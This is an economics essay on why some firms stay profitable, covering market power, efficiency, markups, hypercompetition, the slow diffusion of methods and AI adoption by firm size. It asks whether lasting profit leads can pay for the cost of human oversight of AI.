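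Stierwald (2010) points out in *Determinants of Profitability* that market share is a poor measure of efficiency, because researchers may draw a market's boundaries wrongly and a firm can gain share by selling below cost to drive out rivals. Stierwald instead estimated efficiency directly for 961 large Australian firms from 1995 to 2005, by comparing each firm's actual costs with the costs predicted from its output and its sector's input prices. More productive firms were more profitable, and so were firms whose productivity advantage persisted. Differences between sectors mattered much less for profitability than differences between firms.

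This supports Demsetz, but company accounts record sales in dollars, so a firm that charges high prices may appear to produce more than it does. The productivity estimate and the profit figure also both depend on costs. Stierwald reduced this problem by relating profits to the previous year's productivity.

Large American manufacturers were more profitable than small ones, but their advantage shrank from 1953 to 1983. Schmalensee measured it using twelve definitions of profit, and under every one it shrank by at least 2 percent of its average size per year. The decline began well before the energy crises and foreign competition of the 1970s, and Schmalensee knew of no persuasive explanation for it.

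### Margin and output per unit of capital

Glen, Lee and Singh tried to separate the two explanations by splitting the profit rate into two parts:

profit ÷ assets = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ assets)

They treated the first part, the profit margin, as a rough measure of monopoly power, and the second, sales per dollar of assets, as a rough measure of efficiency. They then estimated λ for each. If efficiency has the higher λ, a temporary gain from better management lasts longer than one from monopoly power. The table shows the averages for six of their seven countries.

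| Country | λ of profit margin | λ of sales per dollar of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mexico | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Jordan | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| South Korea | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Sales per dollar of assets had a higher λ than the profit margin in every country, including Malaysia, which the table omits. Glen and colleagues considered this compatible with Demsetz's view. But the differences in India and Mexico are negligible, and the six-country averages, 0.24 for the margin and 0.36 for sales per dollar of assets, imply half-lives of about six and eight months. The margin was the more persistent part in a third to almost half of the firms.

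Assets may also change slowly regardless of changes in efficiency, which would raise the λ of any ratio that includes them. Glen and colleagues reply that total assets include inventories and unpaid customer bills, which can change quickly. They also offer a less favorable interpretation of their result, in which a high λ means that firms with low productivity are slow to catch up with the best.

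Neither part measures what it is supposed to, which is a more basic problem. The table shows four invented firms that each sell 100 million units a year.

| Firm | Price | Cost per unit | Assets | Profit margin | Sales ÷ assets | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1.00 | $0.90 | $100 million | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Higher price | $1.10 | $0.90 | $100 million | 18% | 1.1 | 20% |
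| Lower cost | $1.00 | $0.80 | $100 million | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Fewer assets | $1.00 | $0.90 | $50 million | 10% | 2.0 | 20% |

The lower-cost firm is efficient in Demsetz's sense, but its whole advantage is in the margin, where Glen and colleagues look for monopoly power. The firm that overcharges has higher sales per dollar of assets, so it looks slightly more efficient than the ordinary firm. Only the firm that needs fewer assets is classified correctly. Splitting profit into margin and sales per dollar of assets can therefore show which part of a profit advantage fades faster, but not whether the advantage came from market power.

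### The dispute over markups

The argument revived when economists began to estimate markups for the whole American economy. A markup is the gap between a product's price and its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the average markup rose from 21 percent of marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in their latest data. The median firm's markup did not change, but the average rose because markups increased at firms where they were already high and because business shifted toward such firms, mostly within industries. This fits the widening profit gap that Frank and Gao found.

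Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so the method infers it from spending on variable inputs, such as materials and production workers. Suppose a firm sells 100 million units at $1 and spends $70 million on these inputs. If 1 percent more input raises output by 0.85 percent, then an extra $0.7 million buys 0.85 million more units, at about 82 cents each. A price of $1 is 21 percent above that. The general formula is

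price ÷ marginal cost = output elasticity × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

where the output elasticity is the 0.85 in the example. If spending on variable inputs fell to $53 million and nothing else changed, the markup would be 60 percent.

Measured markups depend on which costs count as variable. A firm that replaces production workers with software moves spending from variable inputs to overhead, so its measured markup rises even if the higher margin only pays for the software. De Loecker and colleagues reply that markups rose by more than overhead did, and that average profit rose from 1 to 8 percent of sales.

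The elasticity is also hard to estimate from accounts that record output in dollars, because a price rise looks like extra output. And the formula assumes that firms cannot influence what they pay for inputs. If an employer holds wages below what its workers add to output, its spending on labor falls and its markup seems to rise. In some estimates that allow for this, markups have been stable, while the gap between wages and what workers add has nearly doubled.

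Economists who repeated the analysis in 2026 with a fuller sample of the same company accounts found only a modest rise in the average markup. Markups within existing firms had fallen on average, but business had shifted toward firms with high markups. The original working paper, by De Loecker and Eeckhout (2017), also drew a formal comment, a reply from the two economists, and a further response from their critics. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that markups have risen, largely because market share has moved to other firms and spending on variable inputs has fallen relative to sales. They find that output elasticities have not risen.

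Both sides therefore accept that business has moved toward high-markup firms, which is what Demsetz would have expected if those firms have lower costs or better products. It could also happen if high-markup firms bought their rivals or drove them out. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) studied a century of American data and found that concentration rose most in industries that invested more in research and information technology, and that output grew faster there. Collusion restricts output, so this finding favors the efficiency explanation. Other work listed by Brookings (2019) links concentration to lower investment, which fits market power better.

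The evidence suggests that market power and efficiency both contribute to lasting profits, in proportions that vary between industries. Efficiency probably explains how leading firms became large better than it explains why they stay profitable, since Porter's question about copying still needs an answer.

### Which kind of profit can pay for oversight?

A firm can afford human oversight of AI whether its profits come from market power or efficiency, but the way it can lose that ability depends on the source. Suppose two firms would each earn 6 points above the norm without oversight, which costs 2 points. One has a patent with 12 years left. The other has a better production method, but its advantage shrinks by 10 percent a year as rivals copy it.

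The firm with the patent earns 4 points above the norm for 12 years. When the patent expires, competitors may remove most of its 6-point advantage within a few years, and the firm then has to cover the 2-point oversight cost some other way or accept profits below the norm. A court ruling or new technology that makes the patent worthless could do the same sooner. The firm with the better method starts losing its advantage earlier, but more gradually. Its remaining advantage covers the oversight cost for about ten years, or about five if copying shrinks the advantage by 20 percent a year.

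Oversight may also change how long a firm's advantage lasts. If reviews slow product development, rivals can catch up sooner with a firm that depends on staying ahead, while the delay does less harm to a patent holder. If customers value the reviews, oversight can become part of what makes the product better.

A barrier to entry, such as strict regulation, also protects a company's existing rivals, which can still undercut it if they go without human oversight. Collusion would prevent this while it lasted. Without collusion, a company that keeps oversight also needs an advantage over those rivals.

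## Has a profitable lead become harder to keep?

A company's advantage over rivals can pay for human oversight only while that advantage lasts. In *Hypercompetition* (1994), the management scholar Richard D'Aveni claimed that companies had begun to lose their advantages much faster than before. He described flexible, aggressive competitors who move into markets easily, "eroding the advantages of the large and established player" (quoted in Lindskov 2021, a review of the debate).

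D'Aveni blamed changes that spread in the 1980s and 1990s. Companies innovated faster, which shortened the life of each product. Governments opened protected industries to newcomers, companies invested more abroad, and shareholders pressed for quick results.

McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, use an invented example to explain why choosing technologies more often should make profits less stable. Each of 100 businesses has to choose a technology. After every choice, 80 businesses keep their current level of profit, 10 do better and 10 do worse. If a choice commits a business for five years, it chooses twice in a decade, and 64 of the 100 keep the same profit throughout (100 × 0.8²). If a choice lasts only one year, about 11 do (100 × 0.8¹⁰). For 64 to do so with yearly choices, about 96 of every 100 would have to keep their level after each choice.

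### Shorter spells at the top

The main evidence for D'Aveni's claim comes from two studies by Wiggins and Ruefli. Their *Sustained competitive advantage* (2002) followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority had superior results, and those results very rarely lasted long.

Their method compares each firm with others in its industry. Baaij, de Jong and van Dalen (2008) applied it to oil companies in *The dynamics of superior business performance in the long run*. They explain that it ranks firms' results over five years and then puts each firm in a superior, middle or inferior class for the sixth year. One lucky year therefore cannot put a firm in the superior class unless that year was extraordinary.

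The 2002 result does not show a trend, because lasting success may always have been rare. Wiggins and Ruefli (2005), in *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain in a broad range of industries, including some outside manufacturing and high technology. They also found that lasting success increasingly came from a series of short advantages, with a firm finding a new one before the old one ran out.

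The result depends on a small group of firms. Vaaler and McNamara (2010) report in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?* that firms that stayed in the superior class for at least ten years in a row made up 7.8 percent of the observations when Wiggins and Ruefli measured performance by return on assets, and 3.8 percent when they used Tobin's q. Firms in this group were less likely to stay there in the later years of the study, and those that dropped out were less likely to return.

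Vaaler and McNamara object that faster innovation should also disturb the profits of average and weak firms. They tested this on 2,309 American businesses in 31 research-intensive industries from 1978 to 1997. They found no general change in how long businesses kept unusually high or low profits, how long they kept a lead in sales, or how often they disappeared. Only a small group of very profitable businesses found it harder to stay far ahead. These results match Wiggins and Ruefli's for the most profitable businesses but contradict D'Aveni's view of the rest.

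Baaij and colleagues studied 121 companies in the global oil industry from 1954 to 2004. Performance rose and fell in cycles, with a downward trend. The oil industry had unusual shocks, such as the nationalization of oil fields in the 1970s, so the trend may not apply elsewhere.

### A dip in the 1980s

McNamara and colleagues used a much broader sample, which covers about 5,700 lines of business a year in listed American companies from 1978 to 1997. They added a time trend to the standard equation, so that λ could rise or fall steadily over the period:

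profit rate(t) = a + λ × profit rate(t−1) + c × year + d × [year × profit rate(t−1)] + u(t)

The estimates also controlled for economic growth and inflation. If advantages were wearing out faster, d would be negative. The estimate of d was 0.0001 with a standard error of 0.0004, which rules out a steady change in λ of more than about 0.02 over the whole period. λ was 0.67, which gives a profit advantage a half-life of about 1.8 years.

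Lasting differences between businesses raise this λ, as they do in other pooled estimates without firm effects. This is a drawback for measuring how fast luck fades, but it is appropriate for judging whether a lead will still be there next year, because a manager who is 5 points ahead cares about both the temporary and the permanent parts of that lead.

Although there was no steady trend, profits above or below normal faded faster in the mid- to late 1980s than before or after. The share of businesses that disappeared within a year rose from 6 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent in those years. It fell in the early 1990s and was back at 15 percent in 1997.

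McNamara and colleagues also repeated the variance decomposition for every four-year window in the period. The table shows three of the 17 windows.

| Share of variance in profit rates | 1978–81 | 1985–88 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting industry differences | 10.7% | 12.2% | 3.5% |
| Lasting parent-company differences | 0% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| Lasting business differences | 60.6% | 40.7% | 44.6% |
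| All lasting differences | 71.3% | 63.7% | 68.1% |

The total fell and then mostly recovered. The business's own share fell from 61 to 45 percent and stayed down, which could be taken as evidence of hypercompetition. However, the 1994–97 window has 9,301 businesses and 6,691 parent companies, so most parents own a single business. For those companies, the data cannot separate the business's share from the parent's, so the shift from business to parent may not mean much.

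McNamara and colleagues conjecture that deregulation and freer trade caused the instability of the 1980s, and that markets then settled down. They also note that much of the writing on hypercompetition used data ending in the 1980s or early 1990s. A study that stopped in 1988 would have found a clear decline in stability. Hindsight may also have encouraged the belief that leads were becoming harder to keep, since people tend to remember the past as more orderly than it was. Management writers in the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s had also described change as accelerating.

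### Smaller λ, wider gaps

Gschwandtner covered a longer span, 1950–99, split into four overlapping periods. Each period has a new sample, so the later samples could include companies such as Microsoft that did not exist in 1950. The table gives the average λ and the profits, as a percentage above or below the norm, of the third of firms that began each period with the highest profits and the third that began with the lowest. A profit figure below −100 means the firms were losing money.

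| Period | Firms | Mean λ | Top third, start | Top third, long run | Bottom third, start | Bottom third, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | +39 | +15 | −41 | −34 |
| 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | +73 | +42 | −137 | −39 |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | +95 | +43 | −233 | −61 |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | +106 | +70 | −165 | −84 |

Gschwandtner uses λ to measure competition and concludes that competition grew stronger after the American economy opened to foreign trade, then weakened slightly in the last period. The drop in λ between the second and third periods is statistically significant, but the small rise afterward, from 0.02 to 0.04, is not. Correcting for short records raises the four averages to roughly 0.31, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.11, but the drop remains.

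The long-run columns suggest that a profitable lead has become easier to keep. The top third kept 38 percent of its initial lead in 1950–72, 58 percent in 1960–80, 45 percent in 1970–90 and 66 percent in 1980–99. The projected gap between the top and bottom thirds rose from 49 percent of the norm to 154 percent. Gschwandtner also tested whether high initial profits tended to fall. They did in the first two periods, but there was no clear relationship in 1970–90, and in 1980–99 firms that began with high profits tended to gain even more.

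A firm can have a tiny λ and a large, lasting lead because λ describes only the temporary part of its profit. Suppose the norm is a profit rate of 5 percent. A firm that matches the averages for the top third in 1980–99 starts at 10.3 percent and has a long-run level of 8.5 percent. With the group's λ of 0.06, it earns 8.6 percent the next year and about 8.5 percent after that. Nearly all of its temporary profit is gone within a year, yet it remains 3.5 points above the norm. It could pay an oversight cost of 2 percent of assets a year and still earn more than most firms.

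Some of the widening may come from dividing profits by the norm, which makes a constant lead look larger when the norm falls. The database used to calculate the norm contains between 677 and 10,710 firms depending on the year, so its composition changed greatly. The share of the initial lead that firms kept is less sensitive to changes in the norm, but each third contains only 29 to 46 firms, and each sample includes only firms whose profits passed a test for returning to a stable level.

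The fall in λ has an explanation other than competition. Yearly profits in the last period were about five times as volatile as in the first. The merger waves of the 1980s and 1990s were part of the reason, since companies that made more acquisitions had more volatile profits. Mergers and asset growth together explain about 18 percent of the differences in volatility between firms. The profit figures also include one-off items such as write-offs, which lower λ regardless of what rivals do.

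Higher volatility also makes long-run profit levels harder to estimate. The share of firms with a long-run projected profit significantly different from the norm fell from 68 percent in 1950–72 to 41 percent in 1970–90, then rose to 48 percent. Gschwandtner counts the decline as a sign of stronger competition. But when the estimates are noisier, fewer firms will show a statistically significant difference from the norm, even if the differences have grown.

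More volatile profits could also shorten spells at the top, even if lasting advantages haven't changed. If a firm has a permanent lead of 4 points over the norm and its yearly luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, it has a 79 percent chance of staying above the norm for ten years in a row. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 points, the chance falls to 18 percent, although the firm's average profit is the same. Wiggins and Ruefli's five-year rankings smooth out some of this luck, but probably not all of it.

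### Rank and size of a lead

Bennett (2020), in *Changes in persistence of performance over time*, tracked two measures of persistence because a firm can lose much of its lead and still be first. Rank persistence is how likely top-ranked firms are to stay at the top the next year. Autocorrelation is how closely a firm's result this year follows its result last year, which is the idea behind λ.

Rank persistence has risen roughly steadily since the 1980s. In an article about the study, Bennett writes that autocorrelation instead peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until around 2000 and then rebounded. By the end of the data, it was again approaching its mid-1990s lows.

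Four invented firms illustrate how the two measures can give different results. The table lists their abnormal profits, in points, for two consecutive years in each of two decades. The firms' profits are close together in the early decade and far apart in the later one.

| Firm | Early, year 1 | Early, year 2 | Late, year 1 | Late, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +15 | +6 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +5 | +2 |
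| C | −1 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −15 | −6 |

In the early decade, every firm changes rank, because A swaps places with B and C with D. A line through the four points has a slope of 0.6, so on average 60 percent of a profit gap between firms is left after a year. In the later decade, the slope is 0.4 and firm A's profit drops by 9 points in one year, but no firm changes rank, because A is so far ahead of B that it can lose most of its lead and stay first. Persistence therefore falls when measured by the slope, even though the share of firms that keep their rank rises from none to all.

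Bennett thinks something like this happened in the United States, where the top firms pulled so far ahead that more volatile results no longer changed their rank. Slides by Bennett (2020) suggest that much of the gap opened because the weakest firms' profits fell a long way. A matched sample of Western European firms has a similar pattern. Gschwandtner's last period also fits, with a λ near zero and the widest long-run gap between the top and bottom thirds.

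The timing of Bennett's results is harder to reconcile with that of McNamara and colleagues, who found that profits were least persistent in the mid- to late 1980s. Bennett found that autocorrelation peaked in the middle of that decade. Both used American data, so the difference probably comes from how they defined a business and its profit. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) attribute the disagreement over whether hypercompetition exists to inconsistent methods, and call for studies that apply similar methods to new samples and periods.

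Whether a firm can afford oversight depends on the size of its profit lead, and its rank is a poor guide to that. In the later decade of the example, firm B stays second, but its abnormal profit falls from 5 points to 2, so an oversight cost of 2 points would use up the whole lead. Rank matters more for whether customers and investors see the firm as successful compared with its rivals.

### Turnover among the largest firms

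Frank and Gao studied listed American firms from 1971 to 2022 and found that about 30 percent of those in the top fifth exit within five years. That rate is about the same in recent decades as in earlier ones, whereas it would have fallen if top firms had become entrenched. The chances of moving from one size class to another have also been stable. Firms stay large much longer than they stay highly profitable.

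An exit rate of thirty percent over five years is about 7 percent a year, the same rate at which listed North American companies of all kinds disappear. Being in the top fifth therefore seems to offer little protection against exit. But many of these exits are probably takeovers, including some by buyers who wanted the firm's profits. A stable exit rate is good evidence that leaders are not becoming more entrenched, but weaker evidence that rivals are eroding their profits as fast as they used to.

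The number of newly listed firms has fallen sharply since 2000. Frank and Gao link this to rules that made going public more expensive, such as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and to changes that made it easier for private companies to raise money. If they are right, new firms still compete, but outside the stock market. Fewer of them appear in the data that most studies of profit persistence use, which makes recent figures harder to compare with older ones.

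Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms through the Generations*, found that the top American manufacturers of the 1910s, the 1950s and the 2010s mostly date from around 1900. There was still substantial turnover among the top firms, so many of the companies that replaced a leader must have been about as old as the one they replaced. In retail and wholesale, no single generation of firms has dominated for so long.

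Ma and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which an industrial revolution gives firms a technology they can use on a large scale, and the firms that adopt it improve with practice. Changes in market growth or the cost of entry are not enough to produce the pattern. In the model, ordinary ups and downs in productivity cause the turnover. An individual manufacturer could therefore lose its place fairly easily, even though manufacturers founded in that period kept an advantage as a group for more than a hundred years.

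Overall, the evidence does not support a general decline in how long profitable leads last. The strongest evidence of a decline concerns the most profitable firms, and part of it may reflect more volatile profits. There is also no good evidence that leads have become safer in general. A firm that pays for oversight out of a lasting advantage has roughly the same prospects as such a firm had in the 1970s, though it can expect its profits to vary more from year to year.

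All of these records end in 2022 or earlier, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents, and earlier research on software doesn't clearly show how such a change affects leaders. In *Changes in Persistence of Performance Over Time*, an early version of Bennett's study, Bennett and Gartenberg (2016) partly attributed a rise in persistence after 2000 to software making industries more concentrated. The 2020 version concluded that the patterns do not fit the mechanisms economists had proposed. Bennett and Hall (2020) found in *Software availability and entry* that where more software became available, more firms entered and more of the oldest and most established firms left. If AI has the same effect, an old company that relies on its position to pay for human oversight could lose that position sooner than the long records suggest.

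## Why do better methods spread slowly between firms?

Porter's question about what stops weaker firms from copying the leaders is a question about diffusion, the spread of methods between firms.

### How a method travels

Methods spread most directly when employees change jobs. An engineer who moves to a rival brings a lot of know-how, including knowledge of what the old employer tried and gave up. But some employment contracts forbid such moves for a time, trade-secret law limits what the engineer may use, and a rich employer can pay people to stay. Many methods also depend on a whole team and its equipment, so no single person can take them to a rival.

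Suppliers and consultants spread methods because they want more customers. A company that develops a better machine with one manufacturer wants to sell it to all the others. The manufacturer can prevent this with an exclusive contract, or by building the machine itself. Consultants take practices from client to client, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, but small firms often cannot afford to hire them.

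Licensing pays the owner of a method to share it, but it can erode the owner's profit or be hard to enforce. For example, a firm might make a unit for $80 while its rivals need $90, and sell at $90. If it licenses the method for a fixed fee and the rivals then compete the price down to $80, everyone's extra profit disappears. A royalty of $10 a unit would prevent this by keeping the rivals' cost at $90. But the owner would then have to check how many units they make, and a rival that has learned the method may find a way to use it without paying. IPWatchdog (2022), a website about patents, criticizes large technology companies for being reluctant to license out their software inventions and for refusing to pay for other people's.

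A rival can also copy without permission. Patents block this for up to 20 years, and secrecy can block it for longer. Competitors can buy a retailer's goods but cannot see how its software assigns them to trucks. Even a rival that could see everything would have to guess which of a firm's habits make it successful, as Alchian's imitators did.

These routes are hard to observe separately, so the best evidence concerns how fast weaker firms catch up overall.

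### The best firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) uses company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014, covering firms that averaged more than 20 employees. It defines the frontier as the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry and year, about 80 companies in a typical industry. In 2013 the frontier firms produced three to four times as much value per employee as the others. The table shows how fast each group's output per employee grew from 2001 to 2013.

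| Sector | Frontier, per year | Other firms, per year | Rise in the ratio between them over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

The productivity gap between leading firms and the rest widened about as much when measured against capital and labor together as against labor alone, so more machinery per worker does not explain the widening. Higher markups explain less than a third of it, and only in services. Andrews and colleagues infer that the leaders pulled ahead mostly in technology and know-how, broadly defined. However, company accounts do not record spending on brands or staff training as assets, so some of the apparent lead in methods may be a return on that spending.

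Many of the firms at the frontier also change each year. If productivity became more volatile, the gap between them and other firms would widen even if nobody had a better method, because the luckiest 5 percent would look further ahead. Andrews and colleagues checked for this by ranking firms on three-year averages, and the gap still widened. They also found that the firms at the top changed less often over time. In services, 48 percent of frontier firms in 2001–03 had been there a year earlier, compared with 55 percent in 2011–13.

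To measure catching up, they estimated how much a firm's productivity growth depends on how far behind it is:

productivity growth = δ × last year's gap to the frontier + other influences

The estimate of δ fell by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and 2010–14, mostly before the financial crisis. To see the effect, suppose the leaders improve by 2 percent a year and the other firms improve only by copying. If δ is 10 percent, copying closes a tenth of the gap each year, and the gap settles at about 20 percent, where that tenth equals the leaders' 2 percent. If δ falls to 7 percent, followers grow more slowly than the leaders for some years, until the gap reaches about 29 percent and they grow at the same rate again.

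Weaker competition seems to be part of the reason. The share of young firms fell, and older firms that had lost money for at least two years in a row became more likely to survive. Andrews and colleagues also found that, in ten service industries across 14 countries, the gap widened more where governments had removed fewer restrictions on competition. They estimate that the gap in these industries would have widened about 40 percent less if every industry had opened up as fast as telecommunications did. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes reform works equally well everywhere, so it is only a rough guide.

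### Software that firms build for themselves

The economist James Bessen attributes much of the slowdown to software that large companies write for their own use. A program that plans deliveries costs about the same to write for 10 warehouses as for 1,000, so it pays off best for the largest firms. Rivals cannot buy this software or take it apart, and the people who understand it work for the company that wrote it.

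Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found a strong link between this kind of software and rising concentration in American industries, enough to account for most of the rise. The top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. Large firms buy more of everything, so a correlation alone would be weak evidence that software increases concentration. Bessen therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in software use that concentration did not cause. The results depend on the assumption that these differences affect concentration only through software.

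Companies outside the software business now spend more than $240 billion a year on such software, up from $19 billion in 1985, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, which summarizes an essay by Bessen. Consumer prices have little more than doubled over most of that period, so most of the increase is real.

The essay also contains Bessen's main evidence that leaders have become harder to displace. According to Enterprise, a business newsletter that quotes the essay, the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms drops out of the top four within four years has fallen from over 20 percent to around 10 percent. If each rate stayed constant, half of the leaders would lose their places in about 12 years at the old rate and about 26 years at the new one.

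These probabilities are based on firms' rank by sales, so they are weaker evidence about profits. They do not contradict Frank and Gao's finding that top firms exit at a stable rate, because a buyer can keep an acquired business at the top of its industry.

The argument is mainly about firms other than technology companies. Bessen (2021), in *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, calculates that only about 4 percent of software developers work in the industries usually called Big Tech, and that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google together produce 1.4 percent of American gross output. Most developers work in the rest of the economy or for firms that write software under contract. Contractors may spread methods between firms, since they can reuse what they learn from one client when they work for the next.

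A reviewer of Bessen's *The New Goliaths* in the New York Journal of Books objects that the book attributes slow growth, inequality, concentration and the decline in new firms to proprietary software alone. The objection has some merit, since Andrews and colleagues found a large role for regulation, but it does not undermine the narrower claim that such software is hard to copy.

### Akcigit and Ates's model

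The economists Akcigit and Ates ask which single change could have produced several trends in the American economy that seem related, and they identify a change in diffusion as the central cause. Concentration, markups and the profit share have risen, while labor's share of income, the rate at which new firms appear and the movement of jobs between firms have fallen.

In their model, firms in each industry compete by improving their methods, and sometimes they are level while at other times one leads. A follower can catch up through its own research or by picking up the leader's knowledge. The model takes the chance of picking up that knowledge as given. If that chance falls, leaders stay ahead for longer and widen their lead, which lets them charge prices further above cost. Followers and would-be entrants see less to gain and spend less on research. Leaders then face less of a threat, so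 they also have less reason to innovate.

Akcigit and Ates separate a composition effect, the change in how many industries have a dominant leader, from an incentive effect, the change in how firms behave at a given degree of concentration. The composition effect can be large on its own. If each year one firm pulls ahead in 10 percent of the industries without a leader, and the follower catches up in 10 percent of the industries with one, then in the long run half of all industries have a leader. If followers catch up in only 5 percent of the industries with a leader each year, two-thirds have one, even if no firm changes its behavior.

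The model compares four factors, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago: corporate taxes, government subsidies for research, the cost of entering a market, and diffusion. Slower diffusion was the dominant factor. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) repeats the conclusion that slower diffusion can account for most of the trends.

One weakness of the model is that it compares only the causes built into it. Andrews and colleagues mention others. Very low interest rates may encourage leaders to invest more than followers once the gap is wide enough, and firms may put off adopting new technology in recessions. The model also takes the chance of picking up a leader's knowledge as an input, so it cannot explain why that chance fell. Bessen's software, patents and stricter employment contracts are possible reasons. Some of the trends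 are also uncertain. Economists still disagree about how much markups have risen, and a model that reproduces a large rise would be wrong if the true rise was small.

Two other results support Akcigit and Ates. The fall in δ is separate evidence, from many countries, that followers are catching up more slowly. *Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) reproduces most of the trends with a very different model, which simulates many individual firms innovating and imitating. Neither result rules out that something else caused both the slower catch-up and the other trends.

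### Which firms use AI?

AI is the latest method that firms could copy from one another, and official surveys now track its spread every two weeks. The table gives the share of American firms that used AI in any business function, averaged over the six surveys up to October 4, 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated the averages from Census Bureau data.

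| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use hardly varies with size, though it is slightly higher in the smallest firms than in those with 5 to 19 employees. Use is far higher in the largest firms, where it rose from about 30 percent in February to 41 percent. Small firms were still below that February figure in October, so they are more than eight months behind. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026.

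Longer comparisons are difficult because the survey's questions have changed. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which gave much lower figures. Since October 19, 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI, which may change the answers again.

Other sources give very different totals because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for AI in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms use it. Ramp's customers are not typical firms, and the Census figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the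 Census figure for late 2025 and early 2026 from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). A new method can therefore reach a large share of jobs long before it reaches most firms.

The pattern by size is similar in Europe. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 57.7 percent of large enterprises and 17.2 percent of small ones used AI in 2025. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country studied. Indeed Hiring Lab reports a much wider gap. In 2025, 49.9 percent of the largest 1 percent of firms mentioned AI in their job advertisements, compared with 1.3 percent of the smallest third. But a firm that posts one advertisement a year has few chances to mention AI, so this measure exaggerates the difference in AI use.

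### Does AI sold as a service narrow the gap?

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread between firms faster than the software in Bessen's argument, which stays inside the firm that wrote it. AI companies sell their models to anyone with a credit card. A leading retailer cannot stop a small competitor from renting the same model, and neither has to pay for developing it. Bennett and Hall's finding that greater availability of software brought in new firms and drove out old ones also supports this expectation. IPWatchdog quotes Bessen's similar hope that open platforms may speed up diffusion where proprietary systems slowed it.

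One test is to compare AI with older business software. The table compares the shares of small firms (10 to 49 employees) and large firms (at least 250) that have each technology. The figures for the older software come from The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

| Technology | Small firms | Large firms | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
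| Data analysis software, EU, 2025 | 11% | 69% | 6.3 |
| AI, Ireland, 2025 | 17% | 58% | 3.4 |
| Software for planning a firm's resources, EU, 2025 | 41% | 89% | 2.2 |
| AI, United States, autumn 2026 | 22–24% | 41% | 1.7–1.8 |

Small American firms have kept up better with AI than small European firms have with software that has been on sale for decades. The Irish figure is less encouraging, though it is a year older. The countries and survey questions differ, so the table supports only the cautious conclusion that AI is no more confined to large firms than older business software is.

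However, many firms that have AI make only limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and that 66 percent of users rely on it only to assist with tasks. Firms that used it more widely also did better commercially. AI may have improved their results, or successful firms may be able to afford to reorganize more of their work around it. Either way, a firm that subscribes to an AI service still has to do that reorganization itself. Andrews and colleagues suggest that modern technologies require more investment in management and organization than older ones did, which raises the cost of catching up even if the technology itself is cheap.

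AI sold as a service probably narrows the gap in access, but the gap in what firms gain from it could still widen. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about AI's effects, nine in ten reported none on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than frontier firms gained on other firms in a single year in the 2000s. They answered before most of 2026's improvements in AI, so their answers may already understate its effect.

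It is too early to measure how long an early adopter of AI keeps its lead. Among the companies that sell AI, leads have been short. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that OpenAI's share of paying businesses rose quickly from early 2023 and leveled off after most of 2025, and that Anthropic had overtaken it by October 2026. Customers seem to switch or add suppliers fairly easily, so it is hard for any one of them to gain a lasting advantage from its choice of supplier.

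### What slow copying means for human oversight

The slow spread of better methods protects the profits that can pay for human oversight. It also delays the adoption of every cost-saving change, including working without human reviewers. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, most respondents said that people still make the decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) puts full automation at 2 percent.

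The protection is weaker if a rival is the first to do without reviewers. Other firms would copy the practice more slowly, but the rival would keep its cost advantage for longer and could use the savings to take market share from them.

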